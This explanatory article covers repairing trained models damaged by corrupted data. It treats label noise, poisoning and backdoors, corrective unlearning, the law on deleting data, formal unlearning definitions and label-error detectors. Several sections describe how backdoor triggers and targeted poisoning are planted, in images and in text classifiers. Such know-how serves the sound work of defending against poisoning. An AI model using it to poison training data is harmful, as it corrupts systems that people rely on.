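# Debugging trained models by removing the influence of corrupted or poisoned training data

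## What does bad training data do to a model?

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. An image classifier, for instance, learns to distinguish ships from trucks by training on thousands of photographs labelled with what they show. Developers gather such examples in bulk from web pages and hired annotators, and some of the examples are wrong. A label may name the wrong object, a picture may belong to none of the categories, or an attacker may have altered the data on purpose. Training examples whose inputs or labels are wrong, by accident or by design, are called corrupted data. A model trained on corrupted data keeps its effects even if developers later delete the bad files.

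Debugging a trained model means tracing a fault back to the training examples that caused it and then removing their effect. Removing the effect is a form of machine unlearning, a field that developed largely in response to people's requests to have their personal data deleted. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "corrective unlearning" for repairing the harm done by corrupted data, often when developers have found only some of that data.

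### How training fits a model to its examples

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a non-linear function. In a classifier, the last layer produces a score for every category. Training adjusts the weights to make the scores agree with the labels, and the loss measures how much they disagree. The loss for a single example is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability and large when it gives it a low one. The training loss is the average over all the training examples.

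Google's *Linear regression*, a lesson in the company's machine-learning course, breaks the search into a loop: start from random weights, compute the loss, work out which small change in the weights would lower it, make that change, and repeat until the loss stops falling. The direction of the change comes from the gradient, which is the list of the loss's slopes with respect to each weight. The gradient points the way the loss rises fastest, so the update goes the opposite way:

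new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Boston University's lecture notes *NN I* compare gradient descent to a walker lost in mountain fog who looks for the steepest way down, takes a few steps and looks again. The notes use the function 3w² − 4w + 5, whose slope is 6w − 4. At w = −2 the slope is −16, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the first step moves w to −0.4. The second moves it to 0.24, and later steps approach the lowest point, w = 2/3. The same update rule applies to large networks, which have millions or billions of weights and a far more rugged loss surface. Their training usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step (stochastic gradient descent).

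The training loop doesn't check whether labels are correct. The training loss is an average over examples, so its gradient is the average of the examples' gradients. A photograph of a cat labelled "dog" pushes the weights towards values that make the model answer "dog" for that photograph, and this push counts as much in the average as one from a correct example.

A network can fit labels that have no relation to its training images. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a random one, then trained ordinary networks without changing any settings. The networks fitted the random labels essentially perfectly, and training took only modestly longer than on true labels. Each image kept the same random label throughout training, so every pass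 through the data pushed the weights toward the same labels until the networks fitted them. On new images, the networks did no better than guessing because they had learned nothing from the random labels that applied to other images.

Networks can fit even wrong labels because they have so many weights. Zhang and colleagues proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples, where d is how many numbers describe each example. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so about 103,000 weights are enough. One of the networks in their experiment had about 1.65 million weights.

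The finding still stands a decade later, but its implications are limited. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, points out that networks which can fit random labels may still do well on new inputs, so capacity alone cannot explain success or failure. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats the fact that a perfect fit to real data does so little harm as a puzzle in its own right. The most important case for debugging is a training set in which only some labels are wrong. When Zhang and colleagues randomised some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, but their error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks had learned the remaining signal and fitted the noisy part by brute force.

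Networks tend to fit wrong labels later than they fit patterns shared by many examples, and this delay can help people find the wrong labels. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a small network for a single pass through the data from each of 100 random starting points. On real data, the network classified many examples correctly, or incorrectly, almost every time. On random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty. Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks learn simple shared patterns before they memorise the exceptions. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, attributes the delay to gradients from correct examples of one class pointing in similar directions early in training and adding up, while those from wrong labels point in conflicting directions and partly cancel.

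### The kinds of corruption

Label noise means wrong labels on otherwise ordinary examples. *Forget or Fine-tune* (Santana and Cordeiro, 2026) classifies it by what the chance of an error depends on. In random, or symmetric, noise, that chance is the same for every example. With ten categories and an error rate of 20%, a photograph of a ship keeps its label four times out of five and otherwise gets one of the nine wrong labels, each equally likely.

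Label errors often mix up particular classes instead. Annotators working from unclear guidelines may confuse maples with oaks, or an attacker who controls only the labels may swap them. In the standard test of this confusion, Goel and colleagues swap the labels of half the cats and half the dogs in a training set. A model trained on this data tends to mistake cats for dogs and dogs for cats, while its answers on ships and trucks may be unaffected. The broader term "asymmetric noise" covers all label errors that depend on the class, including one-way errors, such as when trucks are labeled as cars but cars are labeled correctly.

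The chance of a labeling error can also depend on the individual image. A cat curled up in poor light is more likely to be labeled "dog" than a cat in a sharp portrait. Santana and Cordeiro consider this image-dependent noise more realistic than random noise, and harder to deal with, because the errors depend on what the images show.

In all these cases the correct label is one of the available categories, but in open-set noise the input belongs to none of them and its label is arbitrary. *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* (2018) gives the example of a zoo map and a cartoon character among images labelled "cat" or "jasmine". A developer can't correct the labels of such images and can only drop the images or leave them in.

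Poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training examples to change what a model does. Its best-known form plants a backdoor, a fault that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Goel and colleagues reproduce an early version. They turn 0.3% of an image's pixels white (about three pixels in a CIFAR-10 photograph) in the bottom-right corner and change the label to one fixed class. After training on enough such images, the model assigns that class to any picture with the white pixels and behaves normally on the rest. In text, the trigger can be an ordinary word. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) uses "Disney" to make a model misjudge whether a passage is positive or negative.

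A targeted attack is meant to change a model's output on a few chosen inputs, and it can leave every training label correct. *Delta-Influence* (2024) includes one called Witches' Brew, which adds an imperceptible pattern to training images and leaves their labels unchanged, so a person checking the images one at a time would find nothing wrong. For example, an attacker might alter some photographs of dogs, all correctly labelled "dog", so that the trained model classifies one specific photograph of a bird as a dog.

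Indiscriminate poisoning, by contrast, lowers accuracy on all kinds of input. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes an early case in which researchers filled spam messages with long runs of words from legitimate mail. A spam filter trained on them began to block legitimate messages. NIST also lists attacks outside the laboratory. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day in 2016, and attackers ran several large campaigns against Gmail's spam filter. Both systems kept learning from new data after release, which let attackers poison them.

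### Regularity: exceptions and patterns

These corruptions differ in how much the bad examples have in common. In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) call this property regularity. They rate random wrong labels as low, a swap between two classes as medium and a trigger as high.

The distinction depends on a precise definition of "memorised", which Schoepf and colleagues take from earlier work by Vitaly Feldman. A network has memorised an example if models trained with the example are much more likely to reproduce its label than models trained on the same data without it. Suppose a picture of a ship is labelled "frog" by chance. A model trained with the picture learns to answer "frog" for it, but a model trained without it answers "ship", because it has learned from thousands of other ships. A model therefore has to learn each random wrong label like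 this one separately.

Suppose 500 images carry a white corner and the label "airplane". A model trained without one of them still learns from the other 499 that a white corner means "airplane", so it gives the missing image that label too. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) describes such a network as treating the trigger like a true feature of the data, such as wings or wheels. The model also applies the rule to new images, which is what the attacker needs. A swap between cat and dog labels is an intermediate case, because the wrong labels follow a consistent pattern but the correctly labelled cats and dogs contradict it.

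Poisoned examples can be harder to find than mislabelled ones. An image of a ship labelled "frog" conflicts with all the other ship images, and a network is slow to fit it. Poisoned images with a shared trigger reinforce one another, and removing any single one barely changes the model, so a method that scores examples one at a time may detect little effect from each. NIST cites the stronger result that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data without some assumption about the attack. Any search for a backdoor must therefore start with an assumption about what makes it different.

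The regularity of the corruption matters at least as much for removing it. Schoepf and colleagues hypothesize that a trigger probably depends on a small group of units in the network, while thousands of unrelated wrong labels leave traces scattered across it. This would explain why a removal method that works on one kind of corruption can fail on another. Their argument about overlooked examples is firmer. If a few poisoned images remain in the training data, the model can learn the trigger again and fail on every input that contains it. A few overlooked random labels mostly spoil the model's answers on the mislabeled images themselves. This damage is small only while such labels are few, since experiments by Zhang and colleagues show that it accumulates.

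### The repair in four steps

A repair has four steps: notice a fault, find the examples behind it, remove their effect and test the result.

NIST notes that indiscriminate poisoning shows up in routine measurements of accuracy. A backdoor barely changes those measurements because ordinary test inputs do not contain the trigger. Developers instead learn of it through internal monitoring, an outside tip-off, complaints about odd predictions, or red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the model.

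The search that follows produces the forget set, the training examples whose influence a removal method should remove. All the other training examples form the retain set, which may still contain undetected corruption. Suppose a training set of 50,000 images includes 500 poisoned images that contain a trigger, and the developers can inspect only a random fifth of the data. They will find about 100 of the 500. The forget set then has about 100 images, and the retain set has the other 49,900 or so, including about 400 that are poisoned. The identified fraction, the share of all corrupted examples that the search has found, is about 20%.

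The most direct way to remove the effect of the forget set is retraining, or training a new model from scratch on the retain set. The new model isn't influenced by the forget set because it never trains on it. But training may take hundreds of passes over the data, and people keep finding errors after a model is finished, so each correction would require another full training run. Santana and Cordeiro mention COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, and DDSM, a collection of mammograms. Other researchers corrected both after publication, and models retrained on the corrected versions improved. Developers may also need to keep a service running during retraining, and Mozafari and colleagues add that the original data may no longer be available because of privacy or licensing. Researchers are therefore interested in methods that adjust the existing model's weights, often in a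 few passes over the data or fewer.

Retraining is expensive, and it repairs a model completely only if the forget set contains all the corrupted data. In the example above, a retrained model would learn from the 400 poisoned images that the search missed and could well acquire the same backdoor.

The final step needs more than one measurement. Goel and colleagues use corrected accuracy, the model's accuracy against the true labels on the kinds of input the corruption affected, and retain accuracy, its accuracy on all other inputs. The affected inputs are those with the trigger in the case of a backdoor, and all cats and dogs if those two labels were swapped. Many studies of backdoors also report the attack success rate, the share of inputs carrying the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. This rate can make a poor repair look good. If a model stops classifying images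 with the white pixels as "airplane" but picks some other wrong class, its attack success rate and corrected accuracy are both zero. Targeted poisoning is harder to test for, since only the attacker may know which inputs to try.

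## How does debugging differ from deleting data for legal or safety reasons?

Developers remove the influence of training data for three main reasons. They may want to repair a fault, such as a model that classifies every picture with a white corner as an airplane. The law may require it because a person has asked a company to delete their photographs, or because a regulator has found that the company had no right to use them. Or developers may want to remove knowledge from a model that could help someone build a weapon. Researchers call all three tasks machine unlearning and often try the same algorithms on them, but the tasks differ in what developers know at the start and what result they want.

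| | Repairing a fault | Honouring a deletion duty | Removing dangerous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who names the data? | The developers, after a search | The person concerned, or a regulator | The developers, who collect examples of the subject |
| Is the list complete? | Rarely | Yes, because the request or order defines it | No, and nobody may be able to complete it |
| What counts as success? | Correct answers on the inputs that the corruption affected | A model close to one that never trained on the data, or no model at all | A model that cannot supply the knowledge in any wording |
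| Who must be convinced? | The developers and the model's users | The person, the regulator or a court | The developers and anyone who tests the model's safety |
| What should happen to accuracy? | It should rise on affected inputs and hold elsewhere | It may fall a little | It should fall on the dangerous subject and hold elsewhere |

### What the law requires

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation to erase personal data, meaning data that identify them, if it has processed the data unlawfully (Velli, 2024). A company can delete a photograph from its files, but it may already have trained a model on the photograph. Whether the company must then change the model depends partly on whether the model itself contains personal data.

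gdpr.blog.hu's *Development and deployment of AI models in a GDPR compliant way* (2024) sets out the position that language models store no personal data. On this view, people can demand erasure from the inputs and outputs of an AI system but have no such claim on the model. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data-protection authorities, disagreed in Opinion 28/2024. The EDPB (2024) concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that authorities must decide case by case, looking at how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from the model. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes the Board's reasoning that training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. The numbers differ from the original data, but someone may still be able to recover the information from them.

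The opinion also covers models that a developer has trained on personal data unlawfully. According to Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal* (2024), an authority may impose a fine, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the erasure of some or all of the training data. It may also order the developer to erase the model itself if that is proportionate given the facts, including whether the developer could retrain it instead. If the developer has since made the model truly anonymous, the earlier violation should not make its later use unlawful, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. National authorities must take "utmost account" of the opinion in specific cases (Jambert and De Cicco, 2025, *The EDPB Consistency Opinion 28/2024 on AI models*).

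On 7 July, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted its newest text on the subject, the draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which is open for comment until 30 October. The draft states that, with current techniques, developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. Its most specific instructions concern especially sensitive data, such as information about health or political opinions, that a company has collected by accident. If a model's output reveals such data, the company should block it immediately, for example with a filter. In the longer term, the EDPB wants companies to consider unlearning as well, and it suggests that algorithms able to guarantee deletion could one day replace filters or retraining.

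In October 2026, European law therefore had no general rule requiring developers to change a trained model after every valid erasure request. An authority can still order a developer to change or delete a model in a particular case. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a commentary from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, criticises the reliance on filters because the data remain in the weights. The Board bases part of its approach on a court judgment about search engines. A search engine can remove a result for one person, who can then check that it has gone, but a developer can't yet do this with a trained model. A similar objection applies to debugging, because a filter that rejects pictures with white corners leaves the backdoor in place for anyone who gets around the filter.

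The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has ordered the deletion of whole models. In *Destruction Emerges as a Powerful Enforcement Measure for AI*, Feigelson, Gesser and colleagues describe a decision that required a company to delete models it had trained on improperly used consumer data. Complying with such an order requires no unlearning algorithm because the company keeps no model to repair.

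The FTC may be moving away from this remedy. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that people view deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", although he said all options remained open. The FTC still orders companies to delete data. Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026) reports a June order against a company whose breach exposed the personal information of more than 10.1 million students, but the report mentions deleting only unnecessary data, not models. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, partly because the order would unduly burden AI innovation. That order barred Rytr from offering a review-generating tool, so the decision to set it aside is only indirect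 evidence about the future of model deletion.

### The formal standard for deletion

Computer scientists define deletion precisely by comparing it with retraining. Let D be the training data, S the forget set and A the training procedure. Then D∖S is the retain set, and A(D∖S) is a model retrained on it. A removal method U changes the original model, A(D), into U(A(D), S, D).

Training involves chance, since the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Two retraining runs on the same data give slightly different weights, so it makes no sense to require that U produce one particular model. The standard instead compares how likely each procedure is to produce any given kind of model. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give a version from earlier work by Seth Neel and others. A method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning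 if, for any training data, any forget set and every set R of possible weight settings,

Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

The first line limits how much more often retraining can lead to R than the removal method, and the second limits the reverse. The number ε controls the permitted ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small extra allowance. Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is 0.01 and retraining produces a model in R 20% of the time. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, the removal method must produce a model in R between about 17% and 23% of the time. If ε and δ are both zero, the two procedures must have identical distributions, and nobody could tell from the weights which one a developer had used.

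A model can meet this standard and still classify the deleted examples correctly. If a company deletes one person's photograph of a dog and retrains its model, the new model will probably still recognise the dog because it has learned from thousands of other dog photographs. Deletion removes only what the model learned from that photograph and could not have learned from the rest.

The standard works for a deletion request because the request specifies S. It can give a useless result when developers have found only some of the corrupted data. Suppose they find only 50 of the 500 poisoned images in the earlier training set of 50,000 and retrain without those 50. The new model meets the deletion standard exactly, with ε and δ both zero, because it was retrained on D∖S. But 450 of the 49,950 images in the retain set are poisoned. The poisoned share has fallen only from 1% to about 0.9%, so the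 new model will very probably learn the backdoor again.

In this example, a successful repair would even violate the standard unless the developer accepted a large ε. Let R be all the weight settings that contain the backdoor, and suppose that 99% of retrained models fall in R but only 1% of repaired ones do. With δ at 0.01, the first inequality requires e^ε to be at least 98, so ε must be at least 4.6. An ε that large lets the two procedures differ almost a hundredfold in how often they produce a given kind of model.

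### What corrective unlearning measures instead

Goel and colleagues define corrective unlearning for this situation. Let S_full be all the corrupted examples and S the ones developers have found. The identified fraction, |S| / |S_full|, is 50/500 in the example above, or 10%. A removal method should raise corrected accuracy even when this fraction is low, without reducing retain accuracy. The best reference model is one retrained without any of the 500 poisoned images. The developers can't train it because they have found only 50 of them, but researchers can in an experiment where they planted the poison themselves.

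Goel and colleagues propose comparing methods by how much of the poisoned data developers must identify before corrected accuracy reaches, for example, 90% of the reference model's. If the reference model correctly classifies 90% of pictures with the trigger, a method would have to reach 81%. A method that reaches this level when developers have found a tenth of the poisoned data is far more useful than one that does so only when they have found nearly all of it.

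This set-up assumes that S is a random sample of S_full. The assumption is reasonable if developers carefully inspect a random part of the training data. It is less reasonable if they learn of the corruption from a tip about one website, because the attacker may have used different images or placed the trigger differently elsewhere.

Goel and colleagues identify three differences between corrective unlearning and deletion for privacy. The goals differ because a person who requests deletion has usually supplied good data, so removing its influence tends to make the model slightly worse, which is accepted for the sake of privacy. Removing corrupted data should make the model better. Some privacy methods push the model towards giving every category the same probability on the deleted examples. This would be a poor way to repair a backdoor, because the repaired model should answer "ship" when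 a picture shows a ship with the white corner that triggers the backdoor.

The reference model also differs. When the list is complete, retraining on the retain set gives the desired model, and researchers only need to find a way to reach something similar with less computation. Goel and colleagues call this a computational problem. An incomplete list adds a statistical problem, because developers have to infer from the known examples what the corrupted data have in common. Results from learning theory suggest that it may be impossible to use the known examples to find the others when the known set is small, each example consists of many numbers and the corruption is hard to detect. In some of Goel and colleagues' experiments, developers have 500 known examples, each consisting of 3,072 numbers.

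Third, a company honouring a deletion request may need a mathematical guarantee of privacy or a test that tries to detect traces of the deleted data, while a developer repairing a fault needs neither and can judge the model by its answers. Mathematical guarantees often understate how much privacy a method provides, so developers who rely on them give up more accuracy than they need to.

Privacy also affects how long a company can keep the forget set. Most removal methods need this set as an input, so the company has to store a person's data after being asked to delete it. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, point out that companies often process requests in batches, which can leave the data exposed to theft for months. They propose storing the gradient of the loss from the end of training and deleting the person's data immediately.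 Subtracting the retain set's gradient from the stored one then estimates the forget set's contribution. A debugger, by contrast, usually wants to keep the corrupted examples because they may help in finding more. Newatia and colleagues test the same method on both tasks, so the differences in purpose don't necessarily require different algorithms.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Knowledge that could help someone develop biological, chemical or cyber weapons poses a different problem, because the training data may be entirely accurate. Developers want the model to perform worse on the dangerous subject. They also usually can't list every text that contributed to the knowledge. Triantafillou and colleagues note that researchers usually work with large language models that someone else has trained, so they may not know what was in the training data, and the examples in their forget set may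 never have been part of it.

The examples therefore only indicate a subject, and removal has to extend to other statements of the same facts. Triantafillou and colleagues cite *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), which found that some methods stop a model from producing the exact text in the forget set but leave it able to produce a paraphrase. This may be good enough if a publisher objects to one copyrighted passage, but it is a failure if the passage contains instructions for making a toxin.

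Unlearning can also remove more than the examples it targets. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2024) reports that training a model to unlearn the steps for theft may also make it unlearn the steps for making a bomb. This helps developers who want to remove harmful answers in general, but a method that generalises this broadly could also remove useful knowledge.

Tests designed for deletion can mislead here. A membership test estimates whether a particular example was in the training data. It may detect none of the examples in the forget set even though the model has learned the dangerous subject from other texts.

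### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers have confused two tasks by calling both "unlearning". They propose "untraining" for removing the influence of the particular examples in S. Its target is A(D∖S), the model retrained on everything else, so the (ε, δ) definition above defines untraining. They would reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole behaviour or concept that the examples represent. Its target is A(D∖S_full), a model retrained without any example of that behaviour or concept, even though the method receives only S.

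In the poisoning example, untraining aims to produce a model like one trained on 49,950 images, while unlearning aims for one trained on 49,500. A model trained on the 49,950 images would still learn the trigger from the 450 overlooked ones, so an algorithm that untrains correctly leaves the model almost unchanged, with its backdoor, which is useless to the developers.

How much untraining changes a model depends on what it could learn from the other examples. If the model would have learned the same things without S, untraining changes nothing. If S contains one picture of a cat labelled "chair", the model has probably memorised that label, and untraining should make it stop answering "chair" for that picture without changing its other answers. If the examples in S also affect how the model treats other inputs, untraining will change its answers for those inputs too.

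On this basis, Triantafillou and colleagues class privacy requests as untraining, along with removing mislabelled, outdated or noisy examples. They class removing dangerous knowledge, backdoors and partly discovered poison as unlearning, and explicitly include the corrective unlearning of Goel and colleagues. This classification helps explain why algorithms designed to imitate retraining on the retain set fail when developers have found only part of the corruption.

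Triantafillou and colleagues consider two alternative views. The first is that researchers already distinguish "data unlearning" from "concept unlearning". They reply that it is unclear whether these terms describe an algorithm's input or its output. Developers can give an algorithm a set of individual examples and end up removing nothing, a single memorised label or a whole concept. Defining each task by its target model avoids this ambiguity. The second view is that new terms are unnecessary if every paper states clearly what problem it studies. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that coordinating terms across a large field would be difficult, but argue that shared definitions would help researchers choose suitable tests and compare results. This reply is less decisive than the first, because researchers can already make the same comparisons when a paper states its target model precisely.

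The distinction between the two targets is sound, but it doesn't sort kinds of corruption as neatly as the classification suggests. Where a task belongs depends on whether developers have found all the corrupted data, not on the type of error. Triantafillou and colleagues note that the two tasks coincide when S contains every example of the behaviour, so removing a backdoor moves from unlearning to untraining if developers find all 500 poisoned images. Correcting mislabelled data can move from untraining to unlearning. If developers have found only a tenth of the swapped labels in Goel and colleagues' cat-and-dog test, the model will still learn to confuse the two animals from the rest.

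Suppose 500 training images have random wrong labels and developers have found 50 of them. They want a model trained without any of the 500, so by the definition this is an unlearning task. But finding a ship labelled "frog" doesn't help them find a truck labelled "horse". The errors produce no shared behaviour for an algorithm to remove, so the developers would do better to search for more errors.

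Even when the known examples share a pattern, they may not determine what it is. Fifty pictures with white corners and the label "airplane" could represent either the rule that a white corner means "airplane" or the whole category "airplane". An algorithm that generalises to the whole category could damage the model's ability to recognise real airplanes. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete forget set doesn't uniquely specify a behaviour, and that some broad capabilities have no clear set of responsible examples.

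For debugging, matching the target model may also be the wrong goal. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of cats and 5,000 of dogs. If half the images of each animal are labeled as the other, the target model, A(D∖S_full), learns about the two animals from only the remaining 5,000 images. A developer who corrected the labels could use all 10,000 and would probably get a more accurate model. That model would fail the definition of unlearning because it differs from the target, even if its corrected accuracy were higher.

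## How are mislabelled examples and outliers found?

Developers must know which labels are wrong before they can correct or remove them, and few can check a whole training set by hand. Automatic detectors score every example so that people can check the most suspicious ones first. The detectors described here can be used without starting from a particular wrong prediction. A developer who has such a prediction can use influence scores to trace it to training examples. Finding deliberately hidden poisons requires other methods.

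Precision and recall measure how well a detector works. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are wrong. Recall is the share of all wrong examples that the detector flags, so it equals the identified fraction. If 1,000 labels are wrong and a detector flags 800 examples, 600 of them wrong, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%.

### Confident learning

The simplest check is to compare each label with the model's own prediction, but this fails if the model has fitted the wrong labels. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, instead use out-of-sample probabilities, which come from a model that did not train on the example. They split the data into four parts, train a model on three and record its probabilities for the fourth, then repeat this until each part has been held out once.

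The next step sets a threshold for each class. The threshold for class j is the average probability that the models give to j on the examples labelled j:

t_j = (1 / n_j) × Σ p(j; x), summed over the n_j examples x labelled j

If the models tend to give cats high probabilities, the threshold for cats rises, so overconfidence about one class does not distort the count.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.8 for cats and 0.7 for dogs, and an image labelled "cat" gets a probability of 0.75 for dog. Its probability for cat can be at most 0.25, which is below the cat threshold, so confident learning counts it as a probable dog. If the image had received 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for cat, it would have reached neither threshold and the method would have left it out of the count, although simply comparing the prediction with the label would have flagged it. If an example reaches several thresholds, the method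 assigns it to the class with the highest probability.

The counts go into a table with a row for each given label and a column for each likely label. The cell in row "cat" and column "dog" holds the number of probable dogs labelled "cat". Because some examples reach no threshold, the method scales each row up to the full number of examples with that label. Suppose 5,000 images are labelled "cat", of which 3,600 are probable cats, 400 are probable dogs and 1,000 reach no threshold. Dogs make up 10% of the images counted, so the method estimates that 500 of the 5,000 are dogs. Developers can flag the 400 directly, or they can flag the 500 images with the lowest probability for "cat", a variant called "prune by class".

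The table can also expose faults in the categories. In the table for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, the largest error count was for 645 images labelled "projectile" that were probably missiles. Another large entry linked two categories both called "maillot".

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every wrong label under certain conditions. The chance of an error must depend only on the true class, not on the individual image. An image of a cat, for example, must also be more likely to be labelled "cat" than an image of anything else is. Finally, the errors in the model's probabilities must be too small to push an example across a threshold.

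Northcutt and colleagues tested the method by switching 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and flagging the examples that the table counted as errors. Recall was 86% to 88% and precision 67% to 70%, depending on how the errors were spread across pairs of classes. At the lower figures, the method finds about 8,600 of the 10,000 wrong labels among 50,000 images and also flags about 4,200 correct ones.

### Watching a model train

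Confident learning requires several extra training runs. Other detectors use a single ordinary run and rely on networks tending to fit shared patterns before exceptions. The simplest, loss ranking, flags the examples with the highest loss. It works early in training, while the model still gives wrong labels a low probability, but becomes less reliable as the model fits those labels.

Area under the margin avoids relying on one moment by averaging over the whole run. The margin of an example is the model's score for the given label minus its highest score for any other class, and the method averages this difference over all E passes through the data:

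AUM = (1 / E) × Σ (score of the given label − highest other score)

An image of a ship labelled "frog" might have margins of −5, −4, −1 and +2 over four passes. The label looks correct after the last pass, but the average margin is −2. A correctly labelled ship with margins of 1, 4, 6 and 7 averages 4.5. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) attributes the low averages of mislabelled examples to conflicting updates, because the other ships in the training set push the model towards "ship" while the wrong label pushes it towards "frog".

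Dataset cartography averages the probability of the given label in the same way, but also records how much that probability varies between passes. This distinguishes examples that the model keeps getting wrong from those on which its predictions fluctuate. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) stresses that cartography and confident learning use different evidence. Cartography flags an example if the model repeatedly fails to learn it, while confident learning flags it if models trained on other examples disagree with its label. Confident learning can therefore catch a wrong label that cartography misses because the model learns it quickly.

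### Outliers in feature space

Confident learning can miss open-set noise, such as a zoo map labelled "cat". If the model spreads its probability over many classes, no class reaches its threshold, and the method leaves the map out of its table of given and likely true labels. Detectors that measure distance are better suited to such images.

Before a network computes its class scores, it turns each input into a list of numbers called features. Training gives similar inputs similar features. A detector can measure how far each example's features lie from those of its ten nearest neighbours and flag examples that are unusually far away. It can also compare labels, flagging an image labelled "cat" if most of its ten nearest neighbours are labelled "dog". A distant example may be an open-set image, which belongs to none of the dataset's classes, or just an unusual example of its class. Even a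 correctly identified open-set image may be worth keeping, since Santana and Cordeiro found that retraining without such images lowered accuracy.

TopoFilter links neighbouring examples of each class into clusters and keeps the largest. *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing* (2026) compares it with area under the margin and confident learning on aerial and satellite images at several noise levels. TopoFilter and area under the margin tended to favour recall over precision, while confident learning balanced the two and gave the best estimates of the share of wrong labels.

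Features from the faulty model can be misleading, because fitting a wrong label moves an image's features towards those of the wrong class. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, using CIFAR-10 images with 39.4% wrong labels. After two passes of training, a vote among each image's ten nearest neighbours flagged 45% of the images. After 40 passes, when the model had fitted 99% of the wrong labels, the vote flagged 9%. Features from a separate model that never trained on these labels avoid the problem, if a suitable one exists.

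In the same experiment, loss ranking became less reliable as training went on. The chance that a random wrong label had a higher loss than a random correct one fell from 98% after two passes through the data to 76% after 40, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a problem for anyone who takes over a finished model without records of its training, because they can measure only the final losses.

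Li and colleagues propose a gradient-based detector for that situation. Once a model has fitted a label, the example's gradient becomes small, but its pattern still shows which weights the example would change most. The detector compares this pattern with the average pattern for each class. For a ship labelled "frog", the nearest other class might be "ship". The detector would then recompute the gradient with that label and flag the image if the new pattern fits better. On the CIFAR-10 labels above, it found 72% of the errors with 97% precision, while comparing predictions with labels found 1%. It was much weaker on text, where it usually flagged no more than 12% of the examples although about 40% were mislabelled. The method is new, and these results come from its developers.

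### Data Shapley

An example can also be judged by whether it helps the model. Data Shapley, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou introduced in 2019, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. Let V(S) be the accuracy of a model trained on a set of examples S, measured on separate examples with trusted labels. The value of example i in a training set D of n examples is

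φ_i = (1/n) × Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

The sum runs over every subset S of D that leaves out i. The term in brackets is the change in accuracy from adding i to S, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such subsets of the same size as S. The formula averages the change over all subsets of each size and then over all sizes. A mislabelled example tends to have a negative value because adding it usually lowers accuracy.

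Data Shapley averages an example's contribution over subsets of the training set, so duplicates of a useful example still receive credit. Suppose a training set contains only two identical photographs, and accuracy is 50% with neither and 70% with one or both. Removing either one leaves accuracy at 70%, so a test that removes one example at a time would give both a value of zero. Data Shapley gives each 10 points, the average of a 20-point gain when it is added first and no gain when it is added second.

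The exact calculation requires training a model on every subset of the data, or 2ⁿ models for n examples. That is 1,048,576 models for 20 examples, and a number with more than 15,000 digits for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. In practice, developers draw random orderings of the data, add the examples one at a time and record how much each one changes the model's accuracy. Even a single ordering of 50,000 images could require 50,000 training runs, so they stop each ordering early once accuracy stops changing much. They can also replace the network with a simple nearest-neighbour classifier, which has an efficient exact formula, but the resulting values describe what helps that classifier and may not apply to the network.

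### The 2021 audit of test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten well-known image, text and audio datasets. They had five crowd workers judge each flagged example, but used only a random sample of the flagged examples from the two largest datasets. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

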